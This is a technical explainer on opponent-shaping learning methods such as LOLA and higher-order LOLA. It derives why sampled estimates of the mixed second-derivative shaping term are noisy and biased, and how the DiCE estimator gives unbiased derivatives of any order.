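# Variance and instability of higher-order gradient estimators in opponent-shaping learners

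## What an opponent-shaping learner has to compute

Opponent shaping is a family of methods in multi-agent machine learning in which a learner chooses its own update to influence how another learner updates. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) proposed the best-known method, LOLA. An ordinary learner needs only the first derivative of its objective. A LOLA learner also needs second derivatives, because it predicts the other player's next gradient step and differentiates through that prediction. Learners that model one another more deeply need third and higher derivatives. These extra derivatives cause much of the method's practical trouble.

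### Two naive learners

Suppose two players learn at the same time. Player 1 controls a list of numbers θ₁, the parameters of its policy, and player 2 controls θ₂. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Each player has its own loss, L₁(θ₁, θ₂) or L₂(θ₁, θ₂), which it tries to make small, and both losses depend on both sets of parameters. (Foerster and colleagues work with returns, which a player tries to make large. A loss is a return with the sign reversed.)

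A naive learner follows its own gradient and treats the other player as fixed. If player 1 is naive, it replaces θ₁ with θ₁ − β∇₁L₁, where ∇₁ is the derivative with respect to θ₁ and β is player 1's learning rate. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) also uses the term "naive learner" for language-model agents that treat their opponent as a stationary part of the environment.

*Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2024) gives two reasons why naive learning goes badly when the players' interests partly conflict. First, the environment is not stationary, because the other player is learning too. Second, such games usually have many Nash equilibria (pairs of policies from which neither player gains by changing only their own), and some of these are bad for everyone.

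The iterated prisoner's dilemma (IPD), the standard test game for opponent shaping, has both problems. Two players repeatedly and simultaneously choose whether to cooperate or defect. In the version that Foerster and colleagues use, mutual cooperation gives each player −1 and mutual defection gives each −2, while a lone defector gets 0 and the cooperator gets −3. Payoffs are discounted by a factor of 0.96 per round. Each player remembers only the previous round, so five probabilities define its policy: one for the opening move and one for each of the four possible previous rounds. It is an equilibrium for both players to always defect, which gives each −2 per round. If both play tit-for-tat, cooperating first and then copying the other's last move, each gets −1 per round.

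Naive learners drift towards defection because their opponents usually reciprocate too little at the start of training. With these payoffs, cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 in the current round and raises the other player's by 2. Suppose the other player looks only at the first player's last move, and is more likely to cooperate after cooperation than after defection by some amount r. Cooperating now then loses 1 and gains 2 × 0.96 × r in the next round, so it is worthwhile only if r is above about 0.52. Tit-for-tat has r = 1, but a freshly initialised policy typically cooperates about half the time whatever has just happened, so its r is usually far below 0.52 and its opponent's gradient points towards defection. Neither player has a reason to raise its own r, either, because a naive gradient leaves out the effect this would have on what the other player learns.

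Experiments support this. With exact gradients, pairs of naive learners in the 2017 LOLA paper ended at an average of −1.98 per round over 50 runs, against −1.06 for pairs of LOLA learners. *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning* (2017) reports that when there are many possible policies, constant mutual defection often has a larger basin of attraction (the set of starting points from which learning reaches a given outcome) than policies that maintain cooperation. In *Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via Opponent-Aware Basin Entry*, Shcherbinin, Redina and colleagues (2026) found that ordinary policy gradient reached cooperation in 8% of IPD runs, and methods that account for the other player's learning in still only 32 to 37%. Accounting only for a player's *own* future learning left the figure at 8%, so the gain came from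 modelling the other learner.

### The LOLA update

A LOLA learner minimises a different quantity:

L₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), where Δθ₂ = −α∇₂L₂(θ₁, θ₂).

This is player 1's loss after player 2 has taken one naive step. The look-ahead rate α is the learning rate that player 1 assumes player 2 uses. The step Δθ₂ depends on θ₁ because a change in player 1's policy changes the gradient that player 2 will follow.

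If the step is small, a first-order Taylor expansion turns the objective into L₁ + (∇₂L₁)ᵀΔθ₂. Its derivative with respect to θ₁ has three parts:

∇₁L₁ + (∇₁∇₂L₁)Δθ₂ + (∇₁Δθ₂)ᵀ∇₂L₁.

The own gradient, ∇₁L₁, is all that a naive learner uses. The response to the predicted step, (∇₁∇₂L₁)Δθ₂, corrects the own gradient for the place where the opponent is about to be. The shaping term, (∇₁Δθ₂)ᵀ∇₂L₁, comes from differentiating the prediction itself. Written out, it is

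−α(∇₁∇₂L₂)∇₂L₁.

Here ∇₂L₁ is the direction in which the opponent's movement would raise player 1's loss. The matrix ∇₁∇₂L₂, the mixed second derivative of the opponent's loss, has one row for each of player 1's parameters and one column for each of player 2's. Its entries show how player 1's parameters affect player 2's gradient. The shaping term combines the two to move player 1 to where the opponent's next step will help player 1 more.

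In the IPD that means becoming more responsive. By the calculation above, player 2 gains 2 × 0.96 × r − 1 from each act of cooperation, where r is now the responsiveness of player 1. Raising r gives player 2 more incentive to cooperate, which is worth 2 to player 1 when player 2 does so. The own gradient omits this effect, but the shaping term includes it and pushes player 1 towards tit-for-tat. The opponent does not have to lose as a result. When Foerster and colleagues set an exact LOLA learner against a naive one, the LOLA learner averaged −1.28 and the naive learner −1.54, and both did better than the −1.99 that two naive learners got.

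A game with one number per player illustrates all three parts. Player 1 controls x and has loss xy, while player 2 controls y and has loss −xy. The only equilibrium is x = y = 0. Player 1's own gradient is y. Player 2's predicted step is αx, so the response to that step and the shaping term are both αx. *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (Letcher, Foerster and colleagues, 2018) uses this game to show that naive learners can spiral away from an equilibrium. With α and both learning rates at 0.1, each naive update multiplies the squared distance from equilibrium by 1.01, while each LOLA update multiplies it by about 0.97. If both players leave out the shaping term, or both leave out the response to the predicted step, the factor is about 0.99.

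In the 2017 paper, Foerster and colleagues dropped the response to the predicted step, reasoning that LOLA is about shaping the direction of the opponent's learning, and left the effect of keeping it for future work. Letcher and colleagues put it back. They also studied LookAhead, an algorithm that keeps the response and drops the shaping term. LookAhead has good convergence guarantees, but its players mostly defect in the IPD, so cooperation there evidently depends on the shaping term. Both versions of the LOLA formula are still in use. *Preference-based opponent shaping in differentiable games* (2024), for example, gives the two-part version.

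Taylor LOLA uses the expansion above, while exact LOLA differentiates L₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂) directly, so it evaluates the derivatives of L₁ at the opponent's predicted new parameters rather than its current ones. Exact LOLA still needs the mixed second derivative of L₂ because it differentiates through Δθ₂. The two methods agree closely when α is small, and they coincide in the xy game because the loss is linear in the opponent's number. In *COLA*, Willi, Letcher and colleagues (2022) found only one game in which the two learned different behaviour, Chicken, where each player can swerve or go straight and a crash is catastrophic for both. At high look-ahead rates, exact LOLA learned to swerve, while Taylor LOLA crashed.

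### Estimating gradients from play

So far every derivative has been exact, which is possible in the IPD because the expected return of two one-round-memory policies has a closed form. With neural-network policies and long sequences of actions, the expected return usually has no closed form, so the learner has to estimate its derivatives from sampled games.

Learners usually use the policy gradient. Let p(τ) be the probability of a sampled game τ under the current policies, and R(τ) its return. Since ∇p = p∇log p, the gradient of the expected return is the expectation of R(τ)∇log p(τ), which a learner can estimate by playing some games and averaging. The factor ∇log p(τ) is a sum of scores, one for each action, where a score is the gradient of the sampled action's log-probability with respect to the policy's parameters. This method is called the score-function estimator, or REINFORCE.

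An estimate of this kind is biased if its average over many repetitions differs from the true gradient. Its variance measures how widely single estimates scatter around that average. Using more samples reduces the variance but does not remove the bias.

In one round against an opponent who defects, cooperating returns −3 and defecting returns −2. The learner cooperates with probability p, and its single parameter is the log-odds of p. Its score function is then 1 − p after cooperating and −p after defecting. At p = ½, one round yields a gradient estimate of −3 × ½ = −1.5 if the learner cooperates or −2 × (−½) = +1 if it defects. These average to the true gradient, −0.25, so the estimator is unbiased. But its standard deviation is 1.25, five times the gradient's magnitude, and the estimate has the wrong sign half the time. Averaging over N rounds divides the standard deviation by √N. Even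 with one parameter and one decision, reducing it to a tenth of the gradient's magnitude takes 2,500 rounds.

The learner can reduce the noise by subtracting a baseline from the return before multiplying by the score. Scores average to zero, so a baseline that does not depend on the sampled action leaves the expected gradient unchanged. In the example, subtracting the average return of −2.5 turns the two possible estimates into −0.5 × ½ and +0.5 × (−½). Both equal −0.25, so the noise is gone. In real games some noise remains, because the return also depends on later moves and on what the other player does.

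For LOLA the learner must estimate the mixed second derivative in the same way, and the sampled version multiplies returns by the scores of both players. In experiments reported in 2017, replacing exact derivatives with sampled ones, in batches of 4,000, lowered the rate at which LOLA pairs learned tit-for-tat in the IPD from 81.0% to 66.4% and raised the standard deviation of their average return across runs from 0.19 to 0.34. The average return of naive pairs stayed at −1.98, but they were already so close to constant defection that it had little room to fall.

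A LOLA learner also needs the opponent's parameters, which a real opponent may not reveal. Foerster and colleagues estimated them from the opponent's observed actions. They report that this adds variance and bias to the gradient, and that the learners cooperated less reliably.

### Two meanings of "higher order"

In this literature, "higher order" can refer to either derivative order or reasoning order. Derivative order is the number of times one differentiates an objective. Reasoning order, n, is the number of levels of "I model you modelling me" that an update contains. A naive learner has reasoning order 0, and LOLA, which assumes a naive opponent, has order 1. In higher-order LOLA (HOLA), a learner of order n + 1 assumes its opponent is a learner of order n.

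A learner's reasoning order determines which derivatives it needs, because each learner differentiates through the update it expects from the other. A naive update contains first derivatives. LOLA places a naive update inside its own loss and differentiates again, which brings in second derivatives. An order-2 learner places a LOLA update inside its loss and needs third derivatives. In general, reasoning order n requires derivatives up to order n + 1. The customary names obscure this, since what Foerster and colleagues call "first-order LOLA" needs second derivatives and their "2nd-order LOLA" needs third derivatives. A learner that looks further ahead, for example by differentiating through ten naive steps of its opponent, has a longer calculation with many second derivatives multiplied together, but it needs no third derivatives and its reasoning order is still 1.

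Raising the reasoning order exposes a learner to two separate failures, one of which is statistical. Foerster and colleagues noted in 2017 that third-order terms are hard to compute from sampled play because of their high variance. Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2018) proved that the estimator they constructed in *DiCE* is correct on average at every derivative order, but an estimator with this property can still vary too widely to be useful with a practical number of samples.

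The other failure is that updates may never converge as learners model one another more deeply, even when they compute every derivative exactly, without sampling. Willi and colleagues prove this for a game with quadratic losses, where all derivatives beyond the second are zero and nothing has to be estimated. At a look-ahead rate of 1, the HOLA update grows without limit as the reasoning order rises.

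## Why sampled estimates of the shaping term are noisy

In terms of the players' expected returns, V₁ and V₂, the shaping term adds

α(∇₁∇₂V₂)∇₂V₁

to player 1's gradient. A learner that sees only sampled games has to estimate both derivatives in this product. The factor ∇₂V₁ is a first derivative, so an ordinary policy-gradient estimate supplies it. The mixed second derivative ∇₁∇₂V₂ needs an estimator of its own, which is usually much noisier.

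### The sampled mixed derivative

Foerster and colleagues derive that estimator by applying the identity ∇p = p∇log p twice. The probability p(τ) of a sampled game is the product of the probabilities of player 1's actions, of player 2's actions and of any chance events. Let S₁ be the sum of player 1's scores over the game, and S₂ the sum of player 2's. Then ∇₁p = pS₁ and ∇₂p = pS₂.

V₂ is the sum of p(τ)R₂(τ) over all possible games. Differentiating it with respect to θ₂ turns p into pS₂. Differentiating again, with respect to θ₁, turns p into pS₁ and leaves S₂ alone, because player 2's action probabilities do not contain θ₁. The result is

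∇₁∇₂V₂ = E[R₂(τ) S₁S₂ᵀ].

To estimate the shaping term, the learner plays many games and averages the product of player 2's return and S₁S₂ᵀ, where S₁ and S₂ are the two players' total scores. S₁S₂ᵀ is a matrix with one entry for each pairing of a player 1 parameter with a player 2 parameter, so it has 25 entries in the iterated prisoner's dilemma (IPD).

This version wastes information, because it multiplies early rewards by the scores of later actions that could not have affected them. A score averages to zero given everything that happened before it. So if either player's score comes after the reward, the product of the reward and the two scores averages to zero too. (If both scores fall in the same later round, this still holds, because the players choose independently.) Dropping these products gives the form that Foerster and colleagues use:

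∇₁∇₂V₂ = E[ Σₜ γᵗ r₂,ₜ (s₁,₀ + … + s₁,ₜ)(s₂,₀ + … + s₂,ₜ)ᵀ ].

Here r₂,ₜ is player 2's reward in round t, γ is the discount factor, and s₁,ₜ and s₂,ₜ are the players' scores in that round. The estimator multiplies each reward by both the sum of player 1's scores so far and the sum of player 2's scores so far. *Stochastic Dimension-reduced Second-order Methods for Policy Optimization* (2023) uses the same product to estimate a single learner's second derivative, with that learner's score sum in both places. Unlike the mixed derivative, this second derivative also needs a term for how the learner's scores change with its parameters.

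The estimator is unbiased, but most of the score pairs it sums add little to its mean and a lot to its variance. By round 150, the product of the two score sums contains 22,500 such pairs. In the IPD, reciprocity shows up mainly in the 149 pairs where player 1 responds to player 2's action from the previous round.

### How the noise grows with the horizon and the derivative order

A toy game shows how fast the scatter in the estimates grows. Two players each choose between two actions at random for T rounds, and every round gives a reward of 1 whatever they do. Each policy has one parameter, the log-odds of the first action, so each score is +½ or −½ with equal probability. Rewards are not discounted, and the estimator uses no baseline. Because the reward is constant, every true derivative is zero, and any nonzero estimate is noise.

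Let Aₜ be the sum of player 1's scores up to round t. It is a random walk with variance t/4. The estimate of the first derivative is A₁ + A₂ + … + A_T. Aₛ and Aₜ share the scores up to the earlier of the two rounds, so their covariance is min(s, t)/4. Summing these covariances over all pairs of rounds gives the estimate a variance of about T³/12.

For the mixed derivative, each reward multiplies Aₜ by the corresponding sum Bₜ for player 2. The two players' scores are independent, so the covariance between rounds s and t is now (min(s, t)/4)². The total comes to about T⁴/96. With n independent score sums, the same argument gives

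2Tⁿ⁺² / ((n + 1)(n + 2)4ⁿ).

| Score sums multiplied | Variance | At T = 150 | At T = 150 with a discount factor of 0.96 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (first derivative) | T³/12 | 281,000 | 2,000 |
| 2 (mixed second derivative) | T⁴/96 | 5.3 million | 12,000 |
| 3 (third derivative) | T⁵/640 | 119 million | 110,000 |

At T = 150 without discounting, each additional derivative multiplies the variance by roughly 20 and so needs roughly 20 times as many games for the same precision. With a batch of 4,000 games, the standard error would be about 8 for the first derivative and about 36 for the mixed derivative.

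The last row understates the variance for two players. A third derivative must be taken twice with respect to one of them, so that player's scores enter twice and the sums are no longer independent. In the toy game this roughly doubles the variance, to about 240 million.

Dropping the scores that come after each reward reduces the variance only by a constant factor. If the learner multiplied the whole return by the whole score sums instead, the variance would be T³/4 for the first derivative and T⁴/16 for the mixed one, which is three and six times as much, respectively. Either way, the variance of the mixed derivative has one more power of T than that of the first.

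### Discounting, baselines and a real signal

Discounting weakens the effect considerably. With the factor of 0.96 that Foerster and colleagues use in the IPD, the effective horizon is about 1/(1 − 0.96) = 25 rounds, so rewards much further away count for little. In the table's last column, the mixed derivative needs about 6 times as many games as the first derivative, and a third derivative needs about 9 times as many as the mixed derivative. With this discounting, lengthening the game further has almost no effect on the noise. Less discounting brings the noise back, but Foerster and colleagues chose a high discount factor for the IPD because cooperation needs a long time horizon.

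The toy game also exaggerates the noise by leaving out a baseline. Its reward is always 1, so subtracting a baseline of 1 from each reward would make every estimate zero. Real rewards are less predictable. *Loaded DiCE* (2019), a paper on baselines for higher derivatives, calls the variance of estimates from raw sampled returns "unacceptable" for both first and higher derivatives.

Noise matters relative to the size of the derivative being estimated. Suppose that in a game of T rounds, player 2 gets +1 in each round when the two actions match and −1 when they differ, both players choose at random, and there is no discounting. The average reward is zero, so subtracting it as a baseline changes nothing. The true mixed derivative is T/4, or 37.5 at T = 150. The variance of one game's estimate is about T³/48, which gives a standard deviation of about 266, seven times the derivative. Reducing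 the standard error to a tenth of the derivative requires averaging over about 5,000 games.

A first derivative in a comparable game takes far fewer samples to estimate. If a player gets +1 for its first action and −1 for its second, the true derivative is T/2, or 75, and one game's estimate has a standard deviation of about 53. Averaging about 50 games reduces the standard error to a tenth of the true value. The mixed derivative needs about 100 times as many games, even when rewards average zero and its true value is nonzero.

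Published variance bounds have a similar form. *Smoothing Policies and Safe Policy Gradients* (2019) bounds the variance of REINFORCE by a quantity that grows as T³ without discounting and is inversely proportional to the number of games. The toy game meets this bound exactly when the learner multiplies whole returns by whole score sums. For a single learner, *Stochastic Second-Order Methods Improve Best-Known Sample Complexity of SGD for Gradient-Dominated Function* (2022) gives bounds that grow as T/(1 − γ)² for the gradient and T²/(1 − γ)⁴ for the matrix of second derivatives.

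These worst-case bounds are too loose for choosing a batch size. With scores of ½, T = 150 and γ = 0.96, the second-derivative bound is more than 20,000 times the gradient bound, whereas the actual ratio in the toy game is 6. Some of the dependence on T comes from the form of the estimator. *A Variance-Reduced Cubic-Regularized Newton for Policy Optimization* (2025) rewrites the single-learner second derivative without a sum over the whole game, so the size of its estimator has a bound that does not depend on T.

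The variance also depends on when rewards arrive. Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, study learners that receive one reward between 0 and 1 at the end of a task, as language models often do in training. For these learners, their bound on the variance of the first-derivative estimate grows as T, the task length, compared with T³ when rewards accumulate. They also measured the noise in two simulated control tasks, as the variance of the gradient estimate divided by the squared length of its mean. Lengthening the tasks from 5 actions to 200 raised this ratio from 13 to 533 in Pendulum and from 144 to 4,032 in HalfCheetah.

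In the toy game, giving a reward of 1 only at the end greatly reduces the variance of both derivative estimates, but it does not make the mixed derivative less noisy relative to the first. The variance is T/4 for the first derivative and T²/16 for the mixed one, so at T = 150 the mixed derivative's variance is 37.5 times as large.

### Multiplying two estimates

The learner multiplies its estimate of the mixed derivative by its estimate of ∇₂V₁, so the product contains noise from both. If the learner computes both estimates from the same games, the product is also biased, even though each estimate is unbiased. The average of a product equals the product of the averages only when the factors are uncorrelated, and estimates from the same games are usually correlated. With a batch of N games, the bias is 1/N times the covariance between the two estimates from a single game.

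One example is a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, with the same payoffs as before, in which both players cooperate with probability ½. Player 2 gains 1 by defecting whatever player 1 does, so player 1's policy has no effect on player 2's gradient. The mixed derivative is therefore zero, and so is the true shaping term.

If we use the same single round to estimate both factors of the shaping term, the estimate is r₁r₂s₁s₂², where s₂² is always ¼. When exactly one player defects, one of the rewards is zero, so the estimate is zero. Mutual cooperation (−1 each) gives 1 × ½ × ¼ = 0.125, and mutual defection (−2 each) gives 4 × (−½) × ¼ = −0.5. Each of these two outcomes happens a quarter of the time, so the estimate averages about −0.094. This pushes player 1 towards defection entirely because the estimate reuses the sample.

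With a batch of N rounds, the bias is −0.094/N and the standard deviation of the estimate is about 0.23/√N. At N = 4,000 the bias is about −0.00002 and the noise about 0.004, so noise dominates any single update. But the bias shifts the estimate in the same direction every time the learner revisits the same policies, while noise tends to cancel over many updates. Splitting the games into two batches, one for each factor, removes the bias but leaves fewer games for each estimate.

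*A Theoretical Understanding of Gradient Bias in Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2021) writes the LOLA estimator with separate samples for its different factors and identifies another bias that this separation does not remove. Exact LOLA evaluates player 1's return at the opponent's predicted new parameters. When the learner predicts the opponent's step from sampled games, those parameters are noisy, and the average gradient over noisy parameters generally differs from the gradient at the average parameters. Taylor LOLA avoids this bias because it evaluates every derivative at the current parameters.

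Liu and colleagues prove that the bias is at most proportional to the standard deviation of the estimated step, so the bound is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of games. In their iterated prisoner's dilemma experiments, a LOLA learner based on the DiCE objective failed when it used 128 games to estimate the opponent's step and succeeded when it used 1,024.

### LOLA with exact and sampled derivatives

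Foerster and colleagues ran LOLA in two small games with both exact and sampled gradients, which gives some indication of how much sampling hurts learning in practice. In the sampled runs, both learners kept their policies fixed during each batch of 4,000 games, and each trained a critic, a learned estimate of future return, to reduce the variance.

In the IPD, sampling lowered the average return of LOLA pairs by only 0.11 per round, to −1.17. The fall in tit-for-tat described earlier was larger, at 14.6 percentage points. If each of the 50 runs per condition counts as one trial, the standard error of that gap is about 9 points, so the data suggest a real loss but don't establish its size. The conditions also differ in more than sampling, because the critic affects only the sampled learners.

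The loss from sampling was smaller in iterated matching pennies, where one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. The only equilibrium is for both to play heads half the time. LOLA pairs reached it 98.8% of the time with exact derivatives and 93.2% with sampled ones, and the standard deviation of their return rose from 0.02 to 0.06. Foerster and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.9 in this game because it made learning more stable, which shortens the effective horizon from 25 rounds to 10. In the toy game, the same change reduces the variance of the mixed derivative from about 12,000 to about 310, so one would expect a smaller loss in matching pennies.

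Sampled LOLA also worked with neural-network policies in the Coin Game, where two players move around a grid collecting coins of two colours. A player gets 1 point for any coin, but the other player loses 2 points if the coin is their colour. Naive learners picked up coins indiscriminately, whereas about 80% of the coins that LOLA learners picked up were of their own colour. The share was about 60% when they had to estimate each other's parameters. These results cannot be compared with exact LOLA, because the return has no closed form.

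These results show that a few thousand games per update can be enough to estimate second derivatives in small environments, though playing that many games may take a lot of compute. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* still lists reliance on "high-variance higher order derivatives" among LOLA's significant limitations.

### Noise that changes with the policy

A batch size that works at the start of training may be too small later. Han and Yang (2026), in *Non-Uniform Noise-to-Signal Ratio in the REINFORCE Policy-Gradient Estimator*, track the ratio of the gradient estimate's variance to the squared length of the true gradient during training. They can compute this ratio exactly for linear and polynomial control systems. It varies sharply between policies and usually rises as the policy approaches the optimum.

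Gaussian policies draw each action from a bell curve around a preferred value. The curve narrows during learning because random deviations from a good action reduce reward. An action's score is its deviation divided by the curve's variance, so scores get larger as the curve narrows. In a one-step linear system, when the curve is narrow compared with the spread of starting states, the noise-to-signal ratio is inversely proportional to the curve's variance.

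Sampling noise can undo what the learner has achieved. In one polynomial system, a single noisy step near the optimum narrowed the curve further, the ratio rose sharply, and the policy collapsed. When Han and Yang repeated the run with a larger batch, the policy collapsed later, and with exact gradients it did not collapse at all. This is good evidence that sampling error caused the collapse, at least in this system. In their experiments with neural-network policies, the ratio and the return also fluctuated together near the optimum, but they did not isolate the cause there in the same way.

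The effect of task length on variance also depends on the policy. In the linear systems, as the horizon grew, the variance levelled off if the policy kept the system stable, grew roughly polynomially at the edge of stability, and grew exponentially if the system was unstable.

Han and Yang study single learners with continuous actions, but a similar problem arises with discrete actions. *From Outcomes to Actions* (2026), which concerns language-model agents on long tasks, splits the variance of the policy gradient into the typical squared size of the score and the variance of the baseline-adjusted return. Rare actions can have very large scores, which amplify noise in the return.

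The effect compounds when an estimator multiplies two players' scores. If both players in the matching game choose at random, every round estimates the mixed derivative correctly, at exactly ¼. If both choose the first action 99% of the time, most rounds give an estimate near zero, and the learner depends on rare deviations. Without a baseline, the variance of a one-round estimate is then about 25 times the squared true value for player 1's first derivative and about 640 times for the mixed derivative.

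Tit-for-tat is nearly deterministic, so the shaping term becomes harder to estimate from samples as LOLA learners succeed in the iterated prisoner's dilemma (IPD). The equilibrium of matching pennies is fully random, which may be another reason why sampling hurt LOLA's performance less there.

### Noise from other players

More players add more noise, because each player's return depends on the random choices of all the others. *Descent-Guided Policy Gradient for Scalable Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (Yang and Liu, 2026) approximates the variance of one player's gradient estimate in an N-player game as a term from that player's own random choices plus N − 1 equal terms, one from each of the other players. The paper tests this in a one-round game where N players each assign a unit of demand to one of N resources and share a penalty for congestion. The measured variance rose from 8.9 with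 5 players to about 5,700 with 1,500 players.

In Yang and Liu's setting, all players share one reward, unlike in most opponent-shaping games, but the same mechanism applies whenever other players' random choices affect a player's return. If each additional player adds an independent +1 or −1 to every reward in the undiscounted 150-round game, each one adds about 2,800 to the variance of the first derivative and about 70,000 to that of the mixed derivative. A LOLA learner with several opponents also has to estimate a separate mixed derivative for each one.

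Some of this noise is avoidable when each player affects only a few others. *Structured Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares gradient estimates that use the states and actions of all agents with estimates that use only those relevant to a given agent. If both kinds of estimate are unbiased, the second has lower total variance. This approach doesn't reduce noise in a two-player game, because neither player can be left out.

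When an estimator multiplies one random factor per player, its noise can grow much faster than linearly with the number of players. *Low Variance Trust Region Optimization with Independent Actors and Sequential Updates* (2026) studies cooperative agents that update one after another. Each agent reweights the old samples to account for earlier agents' updates, using a product of one probability ratio per earlier agent. In a constructed worst case with one state and two actions per agent, the expected weight under the updated policies grows exponentially with the number of agents that have already updated.

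## How DiCE gives correct derivatives of any order

Foerster and colleagues derived the estimator of the mixed derivative in the original LOLA update by hand. A learner that looks several steps ahead, or models its opponent as another LOLA learner, needs longer formulas that are easier to get wrong. Programmers usually avoid deriving such formulas by using automatic differentiation, in which they write an objective and the software applies the chain rule to it. In 2018, Foerster and colleagues introduced DiCE, the Infinitely Differentiable Monte Carlo Estimator, to make automatic differentiation possible for sampled games at any derivative order.

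### Where an ordinary surrogate loss goes wrong

Automatic differentiation does not work on a sampled return directly. Once a game is over, its return is a fixed number, and the derivative of a fixed number is zero. The expected return depends on the policies because they determine how likely each game is. Programmers therefore differentiate a surrogate loss, an expression whose derivative equals the score-function estimate. For one random choice x with probability p(x) and cost f(x), the surrogate is

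log p(x) · f̂(x) + f(x),

where the hat marks a value that the software treats as a fixed number. The derivative is f̂∇log p + ∇f. The first term reflects the change in how often x occurs, and the second reflects any direct effect of the parameters on the cost. On average, the sum equals the true gradient.

Differentiating this surrogate a second time can remove the shaping signal. Player 2's surrogate multiplies the return R₂ by the log-probabilities of both players' actions. Its derivative with respect to θ₂ is R₂S₂, where S₂ is player 2's total score. Since R₂ is a fixed number and S₂ does not contain θ₁, the derivative of R₂S₂ with respect to θ₁ is zero in every game. The correct estimate is R₂S₁S₂ᵀ, whose average is usually not zero. A learner with this error would still respond to the opponent's predicted step but would have no shaping term. It would be a LookAhead learner, which mostly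 defects in the iterated prisoner's dilemma (IPD).

Schulman and colleagues, who proposed the surrogate loss in 2015, suggested building a new surrogate for each further derivative, using the previous derivative estimate as its cost. This restores the missing factor S₁ but can still drop other terms, as Foerster and colleagues show with a small example.

Let x be 1 with probability θ and 0 otherwise. The cost is 1 − θ when x = 1 and 1 + θ when x = 0, so the expected cost is

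θ(1 − θ) + (1 − θ)(1 + θ) = 1 + θ − 2θ².

Its first derivative is 1 − 4θ and its second derivative is −4. The surrogate gets the first derivative right. In the second derivative, the product rule produces the term ∇f∇log p twice: once because θ changes the cost inside f∇log p, and once because θ changes how often each value of ∇f occurs. The hat removes the first copy. The score is 1/θ at x = 1 and −1/(1 − θ) at x = 0, while ∇f is −1 and +1, so each copy averages

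θ · (−1)(1/θ) + (1 − θ) · (+1)(−1/(1 − θ)) = −2.

The other terms average to zero. The true second derivative is therefore −4, but the rebuilt surrogate gives −2.

An error of this size can stop an algorithm from converging. Newton's method uses the ratio of the first derivative to the second to find where the first derivative is zero, which here is θ = ¼. With the correct second derivative of −4, it reaches that point in one step from any start. With −2, each step moves θ to ½ − θ, so starting from 0.4 it alternates between 0.4 and 0.1 forever.

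Second derivatives go wrong in this way when the cost depends directly on the parameters, for example when a learner earns a bonus for keeping its policy random. If rewards don't depend directly on the parameters, the rebuilt surrogate gets second derivatives right but can fail at the third, which learners of reasoning order 2 need. For a policy with one parameter and total score S, the third derivative contains the term R·S·∇S three times, but the rebuilt surrogate contains it only twice.

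### Building the DiCE objective

DiCE attaches to each reward a factor that keeps its dependence on the parameters however often the software differentiates it. Let ℓ be the sum of the log-probabilities of a set of sampled actions. Let stop(ℓ) be the same number with its derivative set to zero, an operation that standard software provides. The DiCE operator is

□ = exp(ℓ − stop(ℓ)).

The exponent is zero, so □ always equals 1, and multiplying a reward by it leaves the reward unchanged. Its derivative, however, is

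∇□ = □∇ℓ = □S,

where S is the sum of the actions' scores. Because □ is still a factor in this expression, differentiating again gives □(SSᵀ + ∇S). The surrogate loss lost the product SSᵀ at this point.

The DiCE operator □ can also be written as p/stop(p), where p is the joint probability of the actions. Its nth derivative is ∇ⁿp/p. Averaging over games weights each game by its probability p, which cancels the denominator. This leaves the sum over games of ∇ⁿp times the reward, which is the nth derivative of the expected reward.

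For a repeated game, the DiCE objective is

J = Σₜ □ₜ γᵗrₜ,

where □ₜ covers every action that either player took up to round t. Its value is the ordinary discounted return. Each reward is paired only with actions that could have affected it, so the derivatives automatically leave out scores that come after the reward.

In the example with the two costs, the objective is □f. Differentiating it twice gives f(S² + ∇S) + 2S∇f + ∇²f. This now includes both copies of S∇f, and its average is −4, the correct value.

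Applying DiCE to player 2's return and differentiating once with respect to each player's parameters gives exactly the estimator of the mixed derivative that Foerster and colleagues derived by hand in 2017. Without a baseline, the two methods give the same estimate with the same noise on the same games. DiCE also gives higher derivatives from the same objective. The software does not need to store the whole matrix of mixed derivatives, because LOLA uses only its product with the vector ∇₂V₁, which automatic differentiation can compute directly.

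### Why the estimates are unbiased at every order

Foerster and colleagues prove by induction that every derivative of the DiCE objective is correct on average. Take a single cost c, and let S be the sum of the scores of the actions that affect it. Define a sequence that starts with c₀ = c and continues with

cₙ₊₁ = ∇cₙ + cₙS.

Each cₙ is an unbiased estimate of the nth derivative of the expected cost. This is true for n = 0. If it is true for n, the (n+1)th derivative is the gradient of the sum of p·cₙ over all outcomes. Since ∇p = pS, the product rule turns this into the sum of p(∇cₙ + cₙS), which is the expected value of cₙ₊₁.

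It remains to show that automatic differentiation produces this sequence. By the product rule,

∇(□cₙ) = □∇cₙ + □Scₙ = □cₙ₊₁.

Differentiating □c₀ n times therefore gives □cₙ. Since □ equals 1, the software returns cₙ, and adding up the rewards completes the proof.

The proof requires □ to include every random choice that affects the cost and whose probability depends on the parameters. This condition is easy to meet for a single batch of games but harder when one batch determines the policy that plays in the next, as in LOLA-DiCE.

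### LOLA-DiCE line by line

LOLA-DiCE uses DiCE objectives to estimate the exact LOLA gradient, without a Taylor expansion. In terms of returns, player 1's update works as follows:

1. Copy the opponent's parameters θ₂ into a working copy, θ₂′.
2. Play a batch of games between the policies θ₁ and θ₂′.
3. Build player 2's DiCE objective from these games and replace θ₂′ with θ₂′ + α∇₂J₂. Keep the record of this calculation, so that θ₂′ remains a function of θ₁.
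4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there have been K look-ahead steps.
5. Play a fresh batch of games between θ₁ and the final θ₂′.
6. Build player 1's DiCE objective from the fresh batch, differentiate it with respect to θ₁, and move θ₁ along the result.

The opponent's real parameters do not change during this procedure. Player 2 can run the same procedure with the roles reversed.

The second derivative enters in step 3. The look-ahead step is α times a first derivative of player 2's DiCE objective. That first derivative still has □ as a factor, so differentiating the step with respect to θ₁ gives α times the sampled mixed derivative. In step 6, θ₁ affects player 1's return both through player 1's own actions and through θ₂′, which changes how player 2 acts. The chain rule adds these two effects, and the effect through θ₂′ contains the shaping term.

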